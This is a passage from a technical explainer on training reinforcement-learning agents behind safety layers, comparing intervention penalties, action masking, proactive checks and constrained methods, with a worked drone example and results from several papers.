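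| Training | Average reward, layer off | Wins, layer off | Average reward, layer on | Wins, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Layer, threshold 0.01, no fines | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Layer, threshold 0.01, fines | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Layer, threshold 0.5, fines | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

All four agents won between 906 and 925 games with the layer on, but the agent trained without a layer won the most when it was off. The penalties closed about half of the reward gap between the agents trained with and without a layer at the strict threshold of 0.01, and helped less at the looser threshold. Results were similar for a second agent, which earned most of its reward from apples and kept away from its opponent.

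One likely reason is the delay between a blocked action and the danger it would have caused. A snake that takes the wrong corridor may not crash until several moves later. The agent is penalised at the crossing and never enters the corridor, so it doesn't learn which later moves lead to a crash and which would still save it. If it takes a wrong turn after the safety layer is removed, it has to choose those moves without having practised them.

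The same thing can happen to the drone. At 7 metres and 2 metres per second, the layer rejects a proposal of −0.5, and a penalty teaches the agent not to make it. If the layer is later removed and the agent proposes −0.5 by mistake, the drone reaches 8.75 metres, moving at 1.5 metres per second. Braking at −1.5 would stop it safely at 9.5 metres, but an acceleration of 0 would make it hit the wall. The agent has never been in this state, because the layer always kept the drone able to stop at or before 8.75 metres. An agent trained without the layer would probably have been in it many times.

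A fixed penalty also does not reflect the degree of danger. Under the strict threshold, the agent loses 100 points for a corridor with a 2% risk of collision, the same as for one that leads to an almost certain crash. A 2% chance of losing 100 points would mean an average loss of only 2 points.

### Ending the episode at an intervention

Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, for agents that will later run without a safety layer. The layer compares the proposed action with what a backup policy would do. If the action raises the estimated risk of harm by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes over and brings the machine to safety.

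The agent learns as if each intervention ended the episode with a penalty, so it can't benefit from the reward that the backup policy goes on to earn. Wagener and colleagues call this a surrogate problem. Under an ordinary penalty of 1, proposing +1 at 7 metres is only 1 point worse for the drone than proposing −1, so a small error in the critic could leave the agent dependent on interventions. In the surrogate problem, proposing +1 is 21.8 points worse.

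This large difference leads to a guarantee about the agent's safety after the layer is removed:

risk without the layer ≤ risk with the layer + ε / penalty

The risk is the probability of harm, discounted so that later harm counts for less. ε is how far the trained agent's return falls short of the best return in the surrogate problem. The proof starts from the earlier inequality, which shows that removing the layer raises the risk by at most the probability of an intervention. If an agent triggers the layer with probability p, it could have earned at least p × penalty more by choosing allowed actions. Since its return is only ε below the best, p is at most ε / penalty.

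The guarantee is useful only if the agent trains to nearly the best return. As before, γ is 0.99 and the highest possible return is 100. With a penalty of 1, an agent that is 0.02 points short of the best return adds at most 2 percentage points of risk. If the agent is 1 point short, the guarantee does not limit the risk, though 1 point is only 1% of the highest possible return. Raising the penalty to 10 would limit the added risk to 10 percentage points if the agent still came within 1 point of the best return. In practice, nobody knows the shortfall ε exactly, because nobody knows the best return.

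The guarantee also requires the layer to leave at least one action open in every state where it blocks something. Otherwise, the agent may gain by heading for a state where every action is blocked. Suppose a route earns 1 point immediately and reaches a fully blocked state T steps later. The route is worth 1 − γ^T × penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 1.01 to deter the agent if the blocked state is one step away, 2.7 if it is 100 steps away, and about 152 if it is 500 steps away. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to take the route and runs into the danger once the layer is removed.

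Wagener and colleagues saw signs of this problem with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. They compared a safety layer that predicted the height one step ahead with one that planned 16 steps ahead, using eight training runs for each setting. With the one-step layer, the robot never broke the height limits during training but was consistently unsafe once the layer was off, whereas with the planning layer it stayed safe.

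They then trained with penalties of different sizes. With both layers, a larger penalty made the robot safer after the layer was removed but lowered its return, as their bounds predict. Larger penalties also made it learn safe behaviour sooner. Any penalty above zero was enough with the planning layer, but the one-step layer needed a fairly large one. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step layer sometimes blocked every action because it intervened too late for the robot to avoid the limit. A designer who sees this pattern could make the layer look further ahead before raising the penalty.

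The quality of the layer's predictions mattered too. In a second task, a simulated point robot followed a circular path between two boundaries. When the layer assumed half the robot's true mass and counted only actual violations as harmful, violations built up during training, and both return and safety after removal got worse. Treating states near the boundary as partly harmful made training much more stable, even with the wrong mass.

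### Separating the filter from the penalty

Yang and colleagues trained a point robot with a filter, with penalties, with both and with neither, so their experiments separate the effect of filtering from that of a penalty.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | not reported | 91.9% |
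| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only a filter became severely dependent on it. With the filter off, this agent did even worse than the one trained with neither safety measure. The reward penalised collisions, but the filter prevented them in training, so the agent had little chance to learn from them.

Adding the penalties raised success with the filter off from 38.7% to 92.7%. Most of this improvement seems to come from the penalties themselves, because the agent that trained with penalties and no filter reached 91.9%, only eight environments in 1,000 fewer. The filter did make training safer and learning faster. It may also have made the agent more robust, since random disturbances to the robot's motion lowered success to 91.7% for the agent that trained with both and 87.6% for the agent that trained with penalties only. Yang and colleagues report no variation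 between training runs, so these smaller differences may not be reliable.

Besides the penalty on corrections, the robot lost points for breaking the *barrier condition*, the rule that limits how fast it may approach an obstacle. This barrier penalty doesn't look like an intervention penalty, but on this task it turns out to be the same as a linear one. The filter enforces a single condition:

a · v ≥ b

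Here v is the robot's velocity and a is the unit vector pointing away from the nearest obstacle or wall. When the robot breaks the condition, the smallest correction that satisfies it has size (b − a · v) / ‖a‖, and the barrier penalty is b − a · v. The two are equal because a has length 1. When the robot meets the condition, the penalty is 0.

The result should therefore carry over to a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, at least on tasks with one active limit at a time. When several limits apply at once, or the vector a doesn't have length 1, the barrier penalty and the correction size can differ. The experiment also provides little evidence about a constant penalty, which would have given the agent no information about how far off its proposals were.

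Yang and colleagues also used a very large weight. They multiplied both penalties by 100, so a correction of 0.1 reduced the robot's reward by about 14 points. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and moving straight towards it at top speed earned 20 points per step. A designer who copies the formula with a much smaller weight can't expect the same result.

### How much a penalty can do

When the safety layer turns safe and unsafe proposals into the same executed action, the agent has no incentive to propose safe actions itself. A penalty can provide one. The point-robot results are the clearest evidence that a penalty can greatly reduce the agent's dependence on the layer, and the half-cheetah results also support this. The penalty has to be large enough, and the right size may be larger for an agent that will lose its layer than for one that will keep it, as it was in the first quadrotor simulation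 by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.

A penalty can lower the chance that the agent enters the states the safety layer blocks, but it doesn't teach the agent how to recover from them, which takes experience of those states. Wind, sensor errors or a small mistake by the policy can still put the machine in one. The point robot with both safety measures failed in about 7% of environments once its filter was off, even though it had been penalised for every correction during training.

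A penalty also provides no guarantee unless the designer can show that the agent almost never triggers the layer. Tests can only put an upper bound on the risk. If an agent completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 0.3% of episodes like those. To support a bound of 0.01%, the agent would need about 30,000 episodes without a violation. Some tests should start with the layer off in states that it would have prevented, because ordinary episodes may never reach them.

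## Ways to cut interventions without a reward penalty

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff tested constant penalties on a simulated robot that had to reach the right button among moving obstacles. The penalties either changed nothing or made the robot avoid the safety layer at the expense of its task. The researchers then looked for ways to prevent interventions without changing the reward.

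### Checking the whole action in advance

The robot's agent picks a new action only every few time steps, but its safety layer checks at every time step whether the robot could still stop safely. An action can therefore pass the first check and fail a later one. When that happens, a failsafe controller takes over partway through the action and the robot brakes abruptly.

Suppose the drone's layer checks ten times a second, while its agent picks one acceleration per second. The drone is at 7 metres, moving at 2 metres per second, and the agent proposes an acceleration of +1. The layer requires the drone to be able to stop by 8.75 metres. After accelerating for 0.2 seconds, the drone could still stop at 8.63 metres, but after 0.3 seconds it could not stop before 8.97. The layer therefore lets the drone accelerate for 0.2 seconds and then brakes fully.

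Thumm and colleagues proposed two methods that check the full action before it starts. Both predict the robot's path if it completes the action and then stops, which would take the drone to 11.75 metres. They compare this path with every place the obstacles could reach in the meantime. If the two overlap, the methods change the action in different ways:

- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions from the full range until one passes the check or it runs out of tries. If none passes, the robot executes a neutral action, such as zero acceleration.
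- **Proactive projection** draws a straight line from the robot to its predicted stopping point and finds how far along it the robot can go without meeting an obstacle. It then plans a movement that stops there. If this movement fails the check, the method shortens it and tries again, and it falls back on the neutral action if nothing works.

For the drone, the clear part of the line ends at 8.75 metres, and an acceleration of −1 lets it stop there. Replacement is less dependable because only a quarter of the drone's accelerations pass the check, so five random draws would all fail about 24% of the time. The drone would then coast at zero acceleration, and the layer would still have to brake after 0.3 seconds. The original layer keeps running underneath both methods, so a poor choice can cause an intervention but not a crash.

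### Letting a multiplier set the penalty

Thumm and colleagues compared these methods with constrained reinforcement learning, which adjusts the penalty automatically. The designer gives each intervention a cost of 1 and sets a limit d on the average cost per episode. The agent then trains to maximise this quantity:

return − λ × (interventions − d)

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier λ with a step size η:

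new λ = max(0, λ + η × (interventions − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. At any moment, the agent is training with a constant penalty of λ per intervention. The designer does not have to choose a weight, but the method keeps the drawbacks of a constant penalty unless the designer uses the correction size as the cost.

The multiplier can also adjust too slowly. Suppose the limit is 5 interventions per episode, η is 0.01, and the agent causes 25. The multiplier rises by 0.2 per update and reaches 2 after ten updates. If the agent then causes no interventions, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per update and takes 40 updates to return to zero. During that time, the agent trains with a penalty it no longer needs and may give up on the task. Thumm and colleagues used the PID-Lagrangian version, which can respond sooner because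 it sets the multiplier from the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

No version can meet an impossible limit, such as one that exploration noise alone exceeds.

A limit on the average is less worrying for interventions than for violations. An agent could meet an average limit of 5 per episode by causing 50 interventions in one episode out of ten, but the safety layer would still prevent harm in that episode.

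### Comparing the three methods

Thumm and colleagues first tested the methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. They used two tasks at two difficulty levels, with ten training runs of 2 million steps for each method. All the agents compared here used the same safety layer and trained with PPO or PID-Lagrangian.

Proactive projection greatly reduced failsafe interventions on all four versions. Its return was higher than the constrained agent's and only slightly below that of the agent with the safety layer alone. Proactive replacement prevented fewer interventions because its random draws often included no safe action.

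The constrained agent was better at avoiding wrong buttons. The safety layer couldn't prevent these presses, because a button can become the wrong one while the robot is touching it, so even a stopped robot may break the rule. A cost limit can cover rules like this that a safety layer can't verify. However, the same limit covered both wrong buttons and interventions, so the agent could have more of one if it had fewer of the other.

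In the second task, which was closer to factory work, a simulated six-joint robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person in episodes of up to 400 steps. With only the safety layer, the trained agent triggered the failsafe controller on 2.5% of steps, or about 10 times per full-length episode. Both proactive methods cut this to around 0.25%, or about once. Replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it slightly. Even after extensive tuning, the constrained agent never learned a policy that both did the task well and triggered few interventions.

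These figures count only the times the failsafe controller took over. The proactive methods also intervene whenever they change the agent's proposed actions, so they replace abrupt interventions with gentler ones and may not teach the agent to propose safe actions itself. Gentler interventions are enough if the aim is to spare the robot and the people near it from sudden braking, but not if the designer plans to remove the safety layer.

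### Masking a list of actions

Masking stops the agent from proposing unsafe actions, so there are none to penalise. Suppose a policy gives four actions equal probability and one of them is invalid. The agent picks a valid action and receives a return of 1. The table shows how a basic policy-gradient algorithm would change each action's score, before it multiplies the changes by its step size.

| Action | Without a mask | With a mask |
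|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Each of the other two valid actions | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Invalid action | −0.25 | 0 |

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that the masked update is the correct gradient for the masked policy. They then compared masking with penalties in a small strategy game, where a PPO agent sent a worker to collect resources. The agent had to select a map square for each order, but usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice was much less likely to be valid on larger maps.

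Four agents trained in each setting for 500,000 steps. The table gives their average return at the end of training. A return of 40 means the agent collected the nearby resources. The last column shows agents that trained with a mask but ran without it.

| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
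| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 30.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

A penalty of 0.01 worked as well as masking on the smallest map, but none of the penalties tested worked on the larger maps. The penalised agents usually learned to stop selecting invalid squares, but they didn't learn to collect resources. On the 10 × 10 map, masked agents found their first reward after about 250 steps, while penalised agents took between 7,850 and 17,150 steps.

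The game probably exaggerates the advantage of masking over an intervention penalty. An invalid order in the game does nothing, whereas a safety layer replaces an unsafe action with a safe one that may earn a reward. An agent behind a safety layer therefore makes some progress even when most of its proposals are unsafe.

The algorithm also has to use the masked probabilities when it updates the policy. Huang and Ontañón tried choosing actions with the mask but calculating the gradient without it. This mismatch is similar to the one that arises when PPO stores executed actions. Returns stayed high, but the policy changed far more between updates. On the largest map, training took 49% of the available steps to reach the target return, compared with 18% for correct masking.

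### Why penalties can suppress useful actions

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain one way that training without a mask goes wrong. Because a policy network uses the same parameters in many states, an update that makes an action less likely in visited states where it is useless can also make it less likely in states the agent has not reached, including the one where it is needed.

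They prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. If there are n actions, all equally likely at first, the probability of the needed action is at most:

e^(−K) / n

K is the total suppression of the invalid action from the updates so far. With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability of choosing that action in an unvisited state is at most 0.016%, down from 2.3% at the start. The bound holds only if the invalid action is worse than some valid one in every visited state and the unvisited state looks similar enough to the visited ones.

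In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent can descend only when it is on a staircase. Without a mask, the agent's probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for over 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50% and 100%.

Zabounidis and colleagues used comparison agents without a mask, but they did not vary an intervention penalty. A penalty would make invalid actions look even worse than valid ones, so it could plausibly strengthen the suppression. For the drone, penalties for accelerating near the far wall might make the agent less likely to accelerate in the middle of the box, where doing so is safe.

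The suppression was temporary. By the end of training, the strongest kind of network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, a much smaller gap than in the strategy game.

### When the mask is removed

Agents trained with a mask can depend on it completely. In Craftax, a simple network scored 30.4 with its mask and −0.9 without it. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return when the mask was removed, so the loss varies by task.

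Zabounidis and colleagues reduced this dependence by training the network to predict which actions are valid while it learned the task with the true mask applied. When the predictions replaced the mask at test time, the simple network scored 28.6, compared with 28.7 using the true mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but this does not guarantee safety. A wrong prediction in a game lowers the reward somewhat, but on a physical machine it could let a dangerous action through.

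A designer could also switch the mask off at random during training, so that the agent learns to act both with and without it. *CAMEL* (2025) does this with TD3, using a mask built from a language model's advice about which actions are likely to be useful. If the mask were there for safety, though, the unmasked steps could cause real violations, so this approach should be used in a simulator.

### Masking a continuous range

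The scaling method described earlier requires the verified range to have the same centre as the full range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three masks for more general convex sets.

The *ray mask* moves each proposal along a straight line towards the centre c of the verified set:

executed action = c + (distance from c to the edge of the verified set / distance from c to the edge of the full range) × (proposed action − c)

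The ray mask measures both distances in the direction of the proposed action. For the drone at 7 metres, the verified range is −2 to −1, so its centre is −1.5. The mask divides a proposed action's distance from the centre by seven if the action is above the centre, and leaves the action unchanged if it is below.

| Proposed acceleration | Executed with projection | Executed with the ray mask |
|---|---|---|
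| +2 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1.14 |
| 0 | −1 | −1.29 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.43 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Each proposal now has a different result, so there is no action aliasing, and the critic's estimate still varies with the proposal, though less steeply. However, the agent has to learn which action each proposal produces in each state. To brake at −1, the drone must propose +2, which would send it into the wall if the designer removed the mask.

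The *generator mask* represents the verified set as a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, and the policy chooses how far to go in each direction. If there are more directions than actions, different choices can give the same executed action, which reintroduces some aliasing. The *distributional mask* takes the policy's original distribution, sets the probability outside the verified set to zero, and rescales the rest.

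Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with random replacement and with no layer, using PPO and ten training runs per setting. In the first three tasks, the permitted set contained only safe actions. In the Walker task, a fixed limit on motor power defined the set, and without a layer, exceeding that limit ended the episode.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
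| Permitted share of all actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No layer | −71.0 ± 19.7 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1 ± 0 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 ± 20.0 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 ± 16.4 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 ± 22.0 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 ± 20.0 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | not tested |

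Masking clearly beat replacement on the seeker and Walker tasks but made little difference on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the permitted set is not too small. The Walker result doesn't fit this, because masking won there even though the permitted set was the smallest of all. None of the agents received an intervention penalty, so the study doesn't show whether masking beats replacement with a well-chosen penalty.

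The distributional mask needs care because rescaling changes the probability of every action. If the policy has density π(a) and a total probability Z of choosing a verified action, the masked policy has this log-density:

log π(a) − log Z

The 2024 version treated Z as a constant during updates. Suppose the drone's policy is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Z is then about 0.16, and the average verified action is −1.26. If the drone executes −1.2 and does better than expected, the algorithm should raise the policy's mean slightly, because −1.2 is above that average. Treating Z as a constant makes the algorithm compare −1.2 with −0.5 instead, so it lowers the mean, with a gradient almost 13 times as large. These errors would cancel over many samples if the advantage estimates were exact, but learned estimates rarely are.

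In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) calculated Z exactly for box-shaped sets and approximated it for others. With this correction, PPO and SAC both learned two seeker tasks on which they had failed with the uncorrected probabilities. But for PPO on the quadrotor with a many-sided verified set, the uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximations.

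### When the verified set is too costly to compute

Masking requires the whole set of verified safe actions at every step. The layer can check a short list of actions one by one, but a continuous set takes more work. The masks of Stolz and colleagues also require a convex set, which can leave out many safe actions. A simple box was often too restrictive for the 2D quadrotor, because the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the thrust of the other.

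Masking also slows training. On the Walker task, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as with plain PPO, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 2.5 times for random replacement. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long. The 2025 paper sped up sampling by drawing ordinary proposals first and using the slower method only if none were in the verified set.

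Some problems have a finite number of actions but too many to list, such as every way of assigning vehicles to deliveries. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) has the policy output scores for the parts of an action, then uses an optimiser to find the permitted combination with the best total. This avoids listing the actions, but the rules for what is permitted must still be in a form the optimiser can handle.

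If the verifier can only check one action at a time, the designer can use a failsafe controller or one of the proactive methods, which check individual paths. In the robot-arm tests, the proactive methods added little computing time, apart from occasional delays when replacement found no safe action.

### The case for using no penalty

Oh and colleagues argue that a good enough filter makes all of these additions unnecessary. Their theorem concerns an agent that trains with any standard algorithm behind a filter and later runs with the same filter. It has four main conditions:

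- Every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever.
- The environment's rules and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect, so it turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and never changes a safe one.
- The filter doesn't change during training.

Under these conditions, the agent never commits a violation, and any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, it is also within ε of the best return any safe policy could earn.

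The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value V. In these equations, f(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a.

- Behind the filter: V(s) = the maximum over all proposals a of r(s, f(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)]
- For safe policies: V(s) = the maximum over safe actions a of r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

In the first equation, the next state s′ follows from f(s, a). Because f leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore maximise over the same set, and each has a unique solution, so V is the same in both. The earlier result on projection also holds for cautious layers, but it compares policies only within the verified set. With a perfect filter, that set includes every safe action.

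The condition matters in practice. If the drone's gauge were at 9.5 metres, a perfect filter would let the drone hover there, but the cautious layer would never let it past 8.75 metres. The drone would then earn nothing, with or without a penalty.

### Testing the theorem

Exact methods for computing a perfect filter don't scale beyond about six state variables. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' experiments had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task, so they trained neural networks to estimate safety and to act as a backup driver. They tested the filter described earlier and another that relied only on the safety estimate. The earlier filter simulated each proposal followed by backup driving, up to 100 steps ahead, and allowed the proposal only if the car could come to a stop.

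Training lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task. The estimating filter allowed some violations, but fewer than ordinary SAC or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that limits violations on average. On the goal task, CPO earned much less reward than the filtered agents in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter earned the most reward, even when CPO trained for longer.

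These results count only task training. Training the backup driver took another 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as either task, although one filter can serve several tasks if the car and the dangers stay the same. The designers also tried several thresholds for the estimating filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations.

The experiments support training without a penalty on these two tasks, but they don't include filtered agents with one.

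### Why training can still be slow

The theorem doesn't limit how long training takes to converge, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

Suppose the drone chooses from 401 accelerations, spaced 0.01 apart from −2 to +2. At 7 metres, the layer verifies 101 of them. If exploration is even, an agent without a mask needs about 4,010 visits to this state to propose each verified acceleration ten times on average, while an agent with a mask needs about 1,010. Both can find the best acceleration eventually, but the agent without a mask spends about three quarters of its visits on proposals that the layer will change.

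An algorithm may also never find a good policy. In the earlier one-step example, the deterministic policy got stuck at 3, and four unpenalised runs stalled in Kushwaha and Biron's cart-and-pole experiments. In both cases, a better policy existed behind the same layer.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which actions the agent has, what the verifier can compute and whether the layer will stay on.

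| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Short list of actions, layer stays on | Mask the unverified actions |
| Continuous actions, verified set convex and quick to compute, layer stays on | Ray or generator mask, or projection without a penalty |
| Verifier can check only one action at a time | Failsafe controller, with a proactive check if sudden braking is a problem |
| Filter close to perfect, layer stays on | Train behind the filter without a penalty |
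| Agent stalls or chatters behind a projection layer that stays on | Add a penalty that grows with the correction size |
| Interventions must stay below a stated average | Multiplier, with a limit that a useful policy can meet |
| A rule that the layer cannot verify | Cost limit or violation penalty for that rule |
| Layer will be removed, training must be safe | Intervention penalty, then tests without the layer in a simulator |
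| Layer will be removed, training is only in simulation | Train without a layer and penalise violations |

A designer can combine some of these methods. A proactive check can soften the interventions while a penalty trains the agent to need fewer of them, as long as the learning tuple keeps the action the agent originally proposed. The penalty should then apply to changes made by either the proactive check or the failsafe controller. Otherwise, the agent could keep proposing unsafe actions without penalty whenever the proactive check caught them first.
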